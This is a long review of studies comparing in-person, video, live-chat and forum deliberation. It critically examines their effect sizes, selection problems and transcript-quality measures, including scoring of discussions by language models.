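A positive d in the last term means that the importance people attach to climate matters more for the vote of those who deliberated. The researchers found a positive and significant d, but no clear effect of deliberation on its own. Among people who rated climate the most important issue, deliberators were 10 percent more likely than controls to support Democratic control. Among those who still considered it unimportant, deliberators were 23 percent less likely to do so. The researchers repeated the test for crime and democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and found that deliberation did not change the link between the importance of these issues and voting.

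This suggests that the event had some lasting effect, and the tests on other issues make a general difference between the two samples a less likely explanation. But deliberation may also have changed who rated climate important. The importance ratings probably come from the follow-up survey, in which case the deliberators and controls who gave the top rating could be different kinds of people. For example, a Republican whom the event persuaded to worry about climate would join the top group of deliberators, with no counterpart among the controls. The analysis therefore does not show that the changes in policy opinions lasted a year.

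### Why the climate poll cannot show equality with meeting in person

The comparison with the control group makes it fairly clear that taking part changed opinions. Deliberators received briefing materials, heard experts answer questions and talked in groups, while controls did none of these things, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole online process. It does not show how much the conversation added to the reading, or whether a human moderator would have added more.

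Selection is also a problem within the online poll, though a smaller one. The deliberators had agreed to spend several hours discussing climate, while the controls had agreed only to answer a questionnaire. The researchers used weights and adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and party, but people who match on these characteristics can still differ in how open they are to persuasion. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,262 people whom the organisers assigned to at least one room, about 300 more than the 962 in the analysis. The larger figure may count some people twice if they logged in under different names. If some of the people missing from the analysis left because they disliked the discussion or its direction, the results would make the process look more persuasive than it was.

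Fishkin and colleagues wanted to know whether the platform could produce the kind of depolarisation that they had found at America in One Room, an in-person poll held in 2019. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, describes small moderated groups at that event discussing the five areas that voters considered most important. The two polls compare as follows:

| | In person, 2019 | Online, 2021 |
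|---|---|---|
| Topics | Immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy | Climate and energy |
| Deliberators | 523 registered voters | 962 people from a national sample |
| Controls | 844 | 661 |
| Moderator | Human | Automated |
| Questions in the policy score | 26, across five topics | 27, all on climate and energy |
| Rule for choosing them | Parties on opposite sides and at opposite extremes | Parties at opposite extremes |

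The comparison between formats would be:

(change among online deliberators − change among their controls) − (change among in-person deliberators − change among their controls)

Each bracket gives a reasonable estimate of what one event did. The difference between them combines the effects of place, moderator, topic, population and two years of political change. Even if both brackets were exactly 0.8 points, the formats might not be equally effective. If people are easier to persuade about solar panels than about immigration, an in-person climate poll might have moved them by 1.5 points, and the online format would have lost almost half of that effect. Restricting the comparison to the environmental questions from 2019 would make the topics more alike but leave the other differences.

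The two polls do support the more modest claim that partisan views can move closer together both in a hotel with a human moderator and on a video platform without one. Before 2021, people could reasonably have doubted that software could achieve this, particularly on a topic as divisive as climate change. This may be the more useful finding for a participant in a large civic programme, where the realistic alternative is no deliberation at all. The size of the change also matters to someone choosing reference judgments, because it affects the final average.

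### When the designers are also the evaluators

Almost all the evidence from separately run polls comes from people who want online deliberation to work. James Fishkin helped to design the first online deliberative poll and co-wrote the comparison of the 2003 pair. Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* describes the platform as a joint project of his centre and the university's Crowdsourced Democracy Team. Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu co-wrote the "parity" chapter and the climate study with others, and Siu also co-wrote the comparison of Japanese transcripts.

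The designers' interest is more likely to have affected which outcomes they emphasised and how they described them than to have made the data wrong. The 2004 paper on the foreign policy polls reports that participants learned much less online, and an outside organisation drew the samples for the climate poll. But the designers used "strikingly similar", "closely match" and "on par" for results that other researchers could have summarised as half the effect, or as equal satisfaction with no evidence on opinions.

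Gelauff and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 chapter, where they decline to claim that their platform is better or worse than others. For the comparison with meeting in person, they refer readers to two randomized trials, the Finnish one and one by Reul and colleagues (2026) in Nepal, where participants discussed agricultural policy on an audio-only version of the platform. They say that the finding of similar opinion shifts "mostly" held in Nepal despite greater technical difficulties. The Nepal trial is also still under review.

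### How format changes who takes part

In practice, an organiser's choice of format also affects who takes part, which researchers try to prevent in randomized trials. Comparisons of separately run polls cannot separate this effect from the effect of the discussion, but other studies have examined it directly.

Baek and colleagues used a telephone survey of American adults from early 2003. A quarter had attended a meeting about a public issue since the start of the previous year, and 4 percent had joined an online discussion about one. Compared with people who met in person, those who deliberated online were more likely to be young, male, white and politically moderate, and they reported more negative emotions. Thirty percent said that their last online discussion had reached a decision about what to do, compared with 54 percent for meetings in person.

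These results are tentative. The survey included only 105 people who had deliberated online, 82 of whom had also done so in person. The online discussions took place in chat rooms and message boards that people found for themselves, whereas a deliberative poll invites a random sample and usually has a moderator. The figures are also from 2003, when the internet was different. Still, participants' impressions of who was there were unreliable. They perceived the online discussions as more racially diverse than the meetings, even though white people were overrepresented online.

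Organisers can counteract some of this selection. According to Stanford News Service, about a third of the participants in the first online deliberative poll had no home computer with internet access, so the organisers supplied the equipment. The participants included a mother at home with small children, a blind woman and a deaf woman, some of whom might have found it difficult to spend a weekend in Philadelphia. Online recruitment can therefore produce a broader group than in-person recruitment if someone pays to remove the obstacles, but it can also exclude people who lack a quiet room or are uncomfortable with the software.

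Automation may also affect who chooses to take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people who broadly matched the German adult population for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as checking facts, summarising contributions or detecting disruption. They randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the process, including its fairness and whether they trusted it.

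People were less willing to take part when the task was described as done by AI, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The researchers randomly varied this description, so it must have caused the difference. This gap was smaller among people who saw benefits in AI for society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among people who saw risks.

The experiment measured stated interest rather than attendance. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI facilitator might still accept an invitation if it came with payment, or forget about the software after ten minutes of conversation. Several of the tasks gave AI a larger role than it has on the Stanford platform, where it mainly runs a queue and a timetable. The experiment shows that the AI label can put people off, but not how many would stay away from a particular event. Organisers who advertise a platform as "AI-assisted"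 may lose some participants who would have accepted if the event had been described as a moderated video call.

This kind of selection is difficult to correct afterwards. Pollsters usually weight their samples by age, gender, education and region, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that the divide over AI does not follow the usual social divisions. A sample could match the population on all four characteristics and still contain too many people who are comfortable with AI. That might hardly matter in a poll about drug policy, but in a poll about how AI models should behave, the attitude that affects who takes part is closely related to the opinions the poll is meant to measure. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone about AI before revealing the format, then comparing those who accept with those who decline.

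## Written discussion over days, live discussion, and thinking alone

Almost all the deliberations compared so far took place live, so participants in each group had to be free at the same time. A written forum removes that requirement and needs neither a hotel nor special software. In *Measuring the ‘deliberative quality’ of an online experimental mini-public*, Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009) say that public authorities consulting large numbers of people are therefore more likely to choose a forum than a live online poll. If discussion adds little, authorities could save more money by having people think through the arguments alone.

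### Live and asynchronous discussion

Strandberg and Berg tested the effect of timing directly in Finland in November 2013. Their 50 participants discussed online either live or asynchronously, and were either identifiable or anonymous. The asynchronous discussions were clearly of higher quality. Being identifiable or anonymous made only a small difference to quality and hardly changed the effect of timing.

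This fits Janssen and Kies's argument, cited in *Taking Political Engagement Online* (Smith, John and Sturgis, 2013), that live chat attracts small talk and jokes while forums suit reasoned debate. It fits less well with the earlier comparison in which asynchronous writers stated positions more than they answered one another. Both results could be right, because a discussion can contain well-argued posts but few real replies. Whether such a discussion is rated as good depends on how much weight the scoring gives to argument and to replies.

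Fifty people is a small sample. With 25 people per timing condition, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. That would put the average asynchronous participant ahead of almost four in five live ones. This calculation treats people as independent, but members of a group copy one another's tone. With groups of six and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the detectable difference rises to about 1.1 standard deviations. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it has probably overestimated the effect's size. The weak result for anonymity is even less informative, because the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

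More time also does not guarantee better writing. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) describes two studies, with 100 and 72 participants, of how long people reflect before posting a short opinion online. The first identified an optimal time, and the second tested four interface features that encouraged people to reflect for about that long. People spent longer reflecting, but the quality of deliberation did not clearly improve. The delays lasted minutes, however, whereas someone who returns to a forum the next day may have read something new or talked to a friend.

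Strandberg and Berg's result is about the quality of discussion, not whether people changed their minds. Experiments that vary only timing and also measure opinion change are very rare, if any exist, so there is no good evidence on whether a forum and a live chat lead the same people to the same opinions.

### Who took part in the British forums

A much larger British trial tested whether forums change opinions at all. Smith and colleagues ran it with the polling company Ipsos MORI, whose survey panel supplied the 6,009 participants. The topics were antisocial behaviour by young people and community cohesion, meaning how well people of different backgrounds get on. After a first survey, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three equal parts:

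- **Discussion:** people could read and write posts in a moderated forum.
- **Information only:** people used an identical site and could write posts, but could not see anyone else's.
- **Control:** people only answered the surveys.

Discussion of each topic lasted ten days. Every two days the organisers opened new threads with written and video material, starting with people's own experiences and moving on to government policy. The minister responsible, Hazel Blears, promised in a welcome video to consider the issues participants raised. The only reward was entry into a prize draw, with an extra entry for every ten minutes spent online. The researchers thought the usual payment of about £100 would be too expensive for so many people.

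| | Discussion | Information only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 2,004 | 2,003 | 2,002 |
| Completed the survey | 1,409 (70%) | 1,305 (65%) | 1,622 (81%) |
| Logged in | 1,073 (54%) | 1,216 (61%) | – |
| Posted at least once | 526 (26%) | 643 (32%) | – |

Only about a quarter of the British participants assigned to discuss wrote anything, while 68 percent of those assigned to the Community Forum's live online groups took part. The asynchronous format may not be the main reason for the gap, because the Community Forum recruited people who had already agreed to deliberate, whereas the British participants had agreed to three surveys and possibly some other tasks.

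More people logged in and posted when they could not see other people's posts. Most of the difference was in how many people logged in, so quarrels on the forum can't explain much of it. The prospect of joining a discussion may have put some people off.

Some groups of invited people were more likely to post than others. Smith and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of posting were about 60 percent higher for women than for men, 80 percent higher for people over 55 than for the youngest group, and 35 percent higher for people with a strong interest in politics. How often people used the internet made no significant difference. People with spare time and an interest in politics still seem more likely to use a forum, even though it has no fixed timetable.

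### Why posters differ from everyone invited

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people to a forum about banning cars from a city centre and use another 1,000 as a control group. In each group, 250 people would post if invited, and they already support the ban more than the rest do. The forum raises support by 0.4 points among those who post and has no effect on anyone else.

| Average support, 0–10 | Would post (250) | Would not post (750) | Everyone |
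|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Invited to the forum | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

A researcher who compared the posters with the whole control group would find a gap of 1.9 points, almost five times the true effect. Most of that gap, 1.5 points, existed before the forum opened. Comparing everyone invited with everyone in the control group gives a gap of 0.1 points. This correctly measures a different effect, that of an invitation on the average opinion of the people who receive it.

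Dividing the 0.1-point gap by the share who posted gives an effect on posters of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 points. This works only if the forum has no effect on people who don't post, which is doubtful because many people read a forum without writing. Smith and colleagues therefore made separate estimates for everyone assigned, for those who logged in and for those who posted. For the last two, they used a statistical model to predict which members of the control group would have logged in or posted.

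The next table shows the average size of the effect, ignoring direction, on nine questions about policy towards young people. Chance pushes every estimate a little one way or the other, so this average would be above zero even if there were no real effect. The table therefore also gives the average that chance alone would produce, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Discussion | Chance alone | Information only | Chance alone |
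|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logged in | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Posted | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Neither the forum nor the information had a statistically significant effect on opinions when everyone assigned was counted. Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference in knowledge either. Only the people who posted in the discussion seem to have changed their minds. They became less supportive of strong legal punishment and of providing more activities for young people, and more supportive of better role models and of monitoring by adults in the neighbourhood.

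The estimates for posters do not fit well with those for everyone assigned. On providing more activities, the model's estimate of the posters' shift is 0.62 points. If 26 percent of people moved that far and nobody else moved, the overall average would have shifted by 0.16. It did not shift at all, with a standard error of only 0.05. Either people who did not post moved in the opposite direction, contrary to the model's assumptions, or the model's predictions of which control group members would have posted were wrong. The size of the effect on posters is therefore very uncertain. These were early results, and Smith and colleagues describe the shifts among posters as modest in their 2013 article.

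### What the forum added to information

Smith and colleagues concluded in 2009 that interaction caused the shifts, because people who posted on the information-only site hardly changed their opinions. They also checked whether the discussion group had read more, but among people who posted, 40 percent of that group had opened the background materials at least once, compared with 63 percent of the information-only group.

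This is suggestive, but the two sets of posters may be different kinds of people. Someone who writes on a site that hides other people's posts may have firmer views than someone who joins an argument. Random assignment guards against such differences only when everyone assigned to each group is compared, and that comparison shows no added effect of discussion. Even that comparison may be biased, because fewer people completed the survey in the discussion and information groups than in the control group.

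Three in five people who posted in the discussion never opened the background materials, so they exchanged views without the balanced information that is supposed to come first in a deliberation. This also raises doubt about treating forum opinions as considered judgments. The 2013 article raises the same concern, describing contributors as a small, self-selecting minority who made little use of the information.

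### Whether the change happens before anyone talks

The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that the important part of deliberation takes place inside people's heads. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) explains that he sees conversation as a way to prompt people to weigh reasons, which they could also do by imagining other people's points of view. Mercier and Landemore argue instead that people need someone to challenge them. A person who meets an objection has to answer it or reconsider, and a group will think of more objections than one person will.

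Goodin and Niemeyer's influential 2003 study of a citizens' jury supports the first view. They found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the discussion. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer similarly found in 2011 that people who took part in online town halls with members of Congress gained most of their knowledge while preparing.

However, information always came first on the jury. Whatever comes first can persuade the people who are easiest to persuade, which leaves fewer people for the discussion to persuade. The prospect of a discussion may also have made the jurors pay more attention to the information. Minozzi and colleagues add that the study had no control group. It shows when attitudes changed, but not what would have happened if the jurors had gone home after the information phase.

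### Replying to written arguments alone

Comparing readers with people who also respond to arguments avoids the problem of order. *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos* (Maier and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an online experiment that did this in autumn 2020, on whether foreigners who have lived in Germany for at least five years should be able to vote. One group of German citizens read three arguments for and three against. A second group read the same arguments, then replied to one from each side, which the researchers had rephrased to look like a post by another participant. A control group read a neutral text about elections. The second group did more than people do on the vote-based written platforms used for AI, but nobody answered their replies.

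Average support was 41 out of 100 beforehand. After adjustment for personal characteristics, people who replied ended up 4.8 points less supportive than the control group, a significant difference. People who only read ended up 3.4 points less supportive, which was not significant. The two groups differ by only about 1.5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.3, so there is little evidence that replying had any effect beyond that of reading.

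Maier and Bächtiger argue that replying had a "clarification effect", meaning that people worked out where they really stood and became firmer in that view. Their evidence is a model in which the effect depends on a person's starting opinion:

effect of reading and replying = −7.5 + 0.11 × starting opinion

effect of reading only = −5.7 + 0.10 × starting opinion

| Starting opinion (0–100) | Reading only | Reading and replying |
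|---|---|---|
| 0 (strongly against) | −5.7 | −7.5 |
| 41 (average) | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| 100 (strongly in favour) | +4.3 | +3.5 |

In this model, deliberation lowered the average person's score by about three points relative to the control group. The article gives the difference as more than seven points, but that figure applies only to people who started at zero. Opponents became firmer in both groups, and replying added less than two points to the effect of reading. If there was a clarification effect, reading seems to have produced most of it.

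When the researchers asked everyone to list arguments on both sides, people who had replied gave about half an argument more than the control group, and people who had only read fell in between. The researchers also used software to score how far the answers recognised several viewpoints and connected them. Both groups scored higher than the control group, but those who had replied scored no higher than those who had only read. People who had replied may have listed more arguments because they had just practised writing about the topic.

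The experiment also lost many participants. The survey company recruited about 450 people, but only 286 finished and passed an attention check. Writing replies takes effort, even in a short task done alone. If more people gave up in the group that had to write, those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the topic.

### Two senators and an immigration debate

Minozzi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of discussion with thinking alone. Between August and October 2017 they recruited residents of Idaho and North Carolina to consider immigration reform, with the cooperation of the US senators Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis. The senators did not take part, but participants knew that they would receive a report of the results. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

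- **Public deliberation:** 198 people talked by live text chat in 39 moderated groups of two to nine.
- **Individual deliberation:** 102 people worked through the same steps and videos in a questionnaire that kept them on each screen for a minimum time.
- **Control:** 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

The next table shows how much higher the two deliberating groups scored than the control group, in percentage points of each scale.

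| | Thinking alone | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes towards the session | 4 | 10 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm when thinking about immigration | 3 | 9 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 7 | 4 |
| Average over all nine outcomes | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Discussion had a statistically significant advantage in every row except knowledge, where thinking alone did better, though that difference could be due to chance. The remaining five outcomes, such as anger about immigration and trust in government, showed no clear difference. The claim that discussion was almost twice as beneficial therefore depends largely on how people felt about the session and about themselves. Minozzi and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the cost of a discussion may outweigh its benefits.

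The second row is the experiment's closest measure of opinion change, but it combines eight questions about whether people felt they had learned something, become less confused, come to respect the other side or changed their position. The experiment did not compare opinions before and after. Someone who enjoyed a conversation may report that it was eye-opening and still give the same answer on border security.

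Discussion also took more time, with sessions lasting 45 minutes to an hour, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for the other two groups' questionnaires. An extra half-hour of thinking might have had some of the same effect. People in the discussion groups also had to turn up at a fixed time, so those who did may have been keener than the other participants. The researchers weighted the results for characteristics such as age, party and interest in politics, but the weights may have missed some of this difference.

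People who avoid conflict seemed to benefit from discussion about as much as others, despite a common worry that they would benefit less. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ most clearly on knowledge. In the Community Forum, people who deliberated learned about 50% more than people who only read, but in the senators' experiment they learned no more than people who thought alone. The earlier Virtual Agora study by Muhlberger and Weber also found that reading raised knowledge and that discussion did not add significantly to it. The results may differ because the Community Forum's comparison group could skim the booklet at home, whereas the questionnaire in the senators' experiment made people slow down. If discussion helps people learn mainly by giving them a reason to pay attention, a well-designed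 questionnaire could have the same effect for less money.

The studies disagree about opinions partly because they measure change differently. Goodin and Niemeyer's study, Maier and Bächtiger's study, and the comparison of everyone assigned in the British trial all suggest that discussing or replying adds little to the effect of information. The senators' experiment suggests that discussion does more to change minds, but only according to participants' own reports. These results are compatible if people notice changes in their understanding that do not alter their answers to policy questions.

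The studies also differ in what they count as discussion. Maier and Bächtiger's participants replied to scripted posts, so nobody could challenge the weak points in their replies. Most participants in the British study never posted. Neither study is a strong test of Mercier and Landemore's argument, which depends on people facing objections to what they have said.

Researchers can test that argument more directly by randomly varying who talks to whom. If reading alone changed minds, it would make no difference which group a person joined. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* sets out a method for measuring the effect of small-group interaction this way. In *Rent Control*, a survey experiment with people about to vote on rent control, the researchers randomly varied the composition of written chat groups. The more of a person's chat partners shared their opinion,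 the less likely they were to change it, however many arguments the group used. Greater use of arguments also moved people from supporting rent control to opposing it. Conversation can therefore change opinions, but part of its effect comes from who is in the group rather than the arguments they make.

Live discussions can also produce different results depending on whether organisers begin by asking everyone where they stand. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three ways of running a discussion in Geneva about political rights for foreigners. Participants either stated a position at the outset, did not, or reflected first. Opinions changed most when nobody had to state a position, but those participants learned nothing measurable, the quality of their discussion was poor and the group strongly influenced them. A large change of opinion is therefore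 not in itself evidence of good deliberation.

*Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) repeats the German experiment with British participants and adds live text discussion. Some people receive the information and others don't, and within each condition people either reply to scripted arguments, discuss the issue with one another or do neither. The conference abstract gives no results. Comparing replies with live discussion should show what a real opponent adds, and comparing people with and without information should show whether discussion can replace reading. But no group holds a written discussion over several days, so the experiment cannot show whether asynchronous discussion leads to the same opinions as live discussion.

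## What transcripts show about reasoning in each format

In Finland, participants in the automated format gave the lowest ratings for how well people justified their opinions, but such ratings may partly reflect how much people enjoyed the event. Transcripts record what people said, and researchers use them to compare the quality of arguments and to see which arguments are associated with changes of opinion. Both uses require researchers to score the discussion first.

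### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), the scale for parliamentary debates mentioned earlier. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people should reach this acceptance by giving and criticising reasons. Habermas also required speakers to be sincere, but the researchers left this out because coders cannot observe what a speaker really wants.

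Coders score one speech at a time. They look for a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done, and score only the parts of the speech that contain one. The index has seven categories:

| Category | What coders record |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if the speaker complains of an interruption or a formal decision cuts them off, otherwise 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason; 1 for a reason without a link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2 for one complete link; 3 for two or more complete justifications |
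| Content of justification | 0 for the interests of particular groups; 1 for neutral; 2a for the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b for helping the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 for only negative remarks; 1 for neither positive nor negative; 2 for at least one positive remark |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | How the speaker treats opponents' arguments |
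| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker looks for a solution that both sides could accept |

In an invented example, four people discuss banning cars from a city centre. Anna wants the ban because a driver knocked her nephew off his bike there last year. Ben calls the ban a reasonable idea but opposes it. He argues that without parking, customers will drive to the retail park instead and shopkeepers will lose trade. Carla asks how many parking spaces there are. Dev supports the ban because fewer cars will mean less exhaust and cleaner air for everyone, and because buses will run faster if they aren't stuck in traffic.

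| | Level of justification | Content of justification | Respect for others' demands | Gives an example or anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | Not coded | Yes |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Carla | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | No |
| Dev | 3 | 2a | 1 | No |

Anna gives an illustration but doesn't explain how the ban would prevent accidents. But the rules count an unstated link if everyone in the debate would clearly understand it, so another coder might give her a 2. Ben's reasoning is complete, but he gets 0 for content because he appeals to the interests of shopkeepers. Carla's question gets no score because it contains no demand, even though the answer might settle Ben's point.

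The last column is the Stanford researchers' criterion for justification, which is not part of the DQI. Anna would probably do best on it, even though she has the lowest DQI level of the three people who made a demand. Two studies can therefore both report that "justification" matters while using quite different definitions of it.

The DQI can also favour one format over another for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of reasoning. Nobody can interrupt a written post, so a forum would get full marks for participation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which applies the index to live text chat, replaces this category with one for engagement in the conversation. Chat users may spread an argument over several short messages. Dev's speech gets a 3, but the same words split across four messages could get a 0 or 1 for each.

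Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues point out in *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) that the DQI has no standard procedure for combining its categories, so researchers also have to choose one. Bächtiger and Lindell add that there are no agreed thresholds for high and low quality. A higher average can show that one format did better than another on the chosen categories, but not that either was good enough.

### Agreement between people and language models

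If coders disagree about the same speech, a difference between formats may only reflect who scored which transcript. The eight research assistants in the 2024 study by Gelauff and colleagues agreed moderately on whether a statement gave examples and whether it built on earlier statements, but only weakly on whether it was novel and whether it would improve the discussion that followed. These criteria leave more room for personal judgment than the DQI's detailed rules.

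On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave lower average scores than the assistants for examples (2.5 versus 3.1) and novelty (2.9 versus 3.4), and slightly higher scores on the other two criteria. Its scores were closer to the remaining assistants' average than those of pairs of assistants on every criterion except examples. Assistants also judged ratings accompanied by a one-sentence explanation, without knowing who had written them. They preferred GPT-4's by a clear margin, although a well-written explanation can make a rating seem more accurate than it is.

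The main advantage of scoring with GPT-4 is its low cost, at less than $4 for a 45-minute session. The researchers estimated that paying one person California's minimum wage to do it would cost four times as much. A constant bias in the scores would do little harm to comparisons between groups using the same format. Bias would matter more in comparisons between formats if, for example, the model scored a rough transcript of speech more harshly than a tidy written post. The validation could not detect such a difference because it covered only 30 statements from a single video event.

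Researchers have used the scores to test the Stanford platform's automated moderator. What people said after a prompt scored slightly higher on average than what they said when the software had skipped one, by no more than 0.07 points. Prompts therefore seem to bring quiet people into the discussion without lowering its quality. Average scores for examples and novelty also differed between events on the platform, and were higher for climate and voting reform than for bullying in virtual reality. Someone comparing two separate events could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of format.

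In newer work, Shizgal and colleagues had language models from different organisations score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament, using the DQI and sets of criteria written by a language model. The models' scores agreed more when the criteria were based on transcripts than when they were based on academic theory. Scores from all the sets of criteria correlated about equally well, at above 0.58, with a separate measure of quality, but this measure also came from a language model, whose assessments people checked.

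Models might agree because they all rate polished language more highly, for example. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), who include the designers of the DQI, make the general point in *Conclusion and research outlook* that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Before using a model to compare formats, researchers would need to check its ratings against people's, separately for speech and for writing.

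### Disagreement in chat and in person

Few transcript studies compare how people reason in different formats. In *Context and Medium Matter*, Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber (2015) did so by looking closely at how people disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 students at an American university to ten groups of seven, five meeting around a table and five using live text chat. The groups received short, neutral briefings on clean air policy and police searches, and discussed the two topics for an average of 93 minutes in total.

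Some of the records were missing, so the researchers analysed four groups in each format. They distinguished polite disagreements, which begin with a phrase such as "I agree, but", from bold ones such as "no" or "you're wrong". People who met in person disagreed more often and more boldly, and kept disagreements going longer. This goes against the idea that being in the same room mainly makes people conform, since they would then object less.

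The transcripts suggest why disagreements faded in chat. Participants often discussed several subjects at once. One student wrote that he didn't think something was true, but he could have been replying to any of three earlier messages, and nobody asked which. Another complained that too many questions at once had confused him. Two of the chat groups used votes to find out what everyone thought, whereas people meeting in person could probably nod. In one of those chat groups, votes made up 28 percent of all messages.

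The evidence on the amount of disagreement is limited. One in-person group produced 40 bold disagreements, the next highest produced 18, and the highest chat group produced 14, so a single argumentative group accounts for much of the gap between formats. The researchers interpreted the conversations closely but did not test the difference statistically, and they call their conclusions tentative. However, only half of one in-person group's discussion was recorded, so the in-person total is probably too low.

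Swearing and remarks close to personal attacks were more common in chat, even though disagreement was rarer. This may explain why Min judged his typed discussions more direct and heated, since a few sharp messages can make a discussion seem hostile even when nobody pursues an argument.

In *Online Social Regulation*, Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes had 32 groups of three discuss controversial topics both in person and by text chat. A fourth member who worked for the researchers expressed a right-wing opinion that stood out from the others. In chat, people responded less to one another and were less ambiguous. They also felt more ignored and thought the others were less inhibited. Differences in personality cannot explain the result because the same people used both formats.

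Both experiments compare in-person discussion with live chat, so they provide little evidence about video or forums. The Stanford platform lets one person speak at a time, which should prevent tangled conversations, but the queue could cause a similar problem because three other people may speak before someone can answer a point. A forum can keep replies together in threads, and in the timing experiment in Finland, coders rated asynchronous discussions more highly than live ones.

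### Which arguments go with changes of opinion

Most studies that link transcripts to opinion change describe a single format, so they can suggest what a cheaper format needs to preserve but can't show whether it does. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analyzes 264 people in 15 groups from a January 2004 online deliberative poll about issues in the US presidential primaries. Participants met for five one-hour sessions with a human moderator and could hear but not see one another.

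Coders rated each statement's level of justification on the DQI's scale. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also recorded whether each statement addressed a particular person or the whole group. About 75 percent of statements addressed to one person contained at least one complete justification, compared with 41 percent of those addressed to the whole group.

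Westwood counted the justified arguments that each person received from more liberal and more conservative members of their group. On the four issues tested, each argument from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points in a liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative members were associated with shifts of up to 0.1 points in a conservative direction, which were significant on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict opinion change. Westwood notes that the issues were well known and highly partisan, so the results may not apply to obscure topics.

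Part of this pattern could arise without persuasion. For someone who starts at the conservative end of the scale, almost everyone else is more liberal, so most of the arguments they receive will count as liberal. They are also likely to give a more moderate answer the second time, even without discussion. Westwood's model adjusts for how far people started from their group's median, but not for whether they started above or below it. Participants also chose whom to address, and may have picked those who already seemed to be wavering.

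*Beyond Polarization* uses far more data, from three events on the Stanford platform. Two events run with the technology company Meta, on virtual reality in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, had control groups that only answered the surveys. The researchers measured whether people changed position relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

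Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before deliberation and 3, 7 and 6 afterwards. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. If everyone had moved up by one point, τ would have stayed at 1. The share of pairs that reverse is (1 − τ)/2.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
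| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Pairs changed order more often among deliberators than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. The pattern is very consistent, although the questions are not independent tests because the same people answered all of them. The effect is small. Most of the swapping happened in the control groups too, so deliberation added about two or three swaps per hundred pairs. Extreme opinions softened slightly more among deliberators than among controls. The controls received no briefing materials, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading.

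The third event, in 2021, had no control group, but its transcripts could be matched to survey answers. It involved 617 people, in partnership with 38 American colleges and universities. They discussed eight proposals on political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. Language models coded 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), and for novelty and justification. In simplified form, the researchers' model for each group is:

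change in average opinion = 1.60 × support + 0.47 × support × justification + other terms

Support and justification are a group's averages relative to those of other groups. The model's other terms include novelty, starting opinions and the topic. For a group with average justification and support half a point above average, the model predicts an extra shift of 0.8 points on the 0–10 scale. If justification is also one point above average, the predicted extra shift is about 1 point. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved towards the view others expressed, though somewhat less.

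The corresponding figure for novelty was −0.12 and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that how people argue may matter more than whether they say anything new, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the null result. The two estimates differ by 0.59, with a standard error of roughly 0.36 if their errors are independent, so the difference is not statistically significant and the data do not establish that one matters more than the other.

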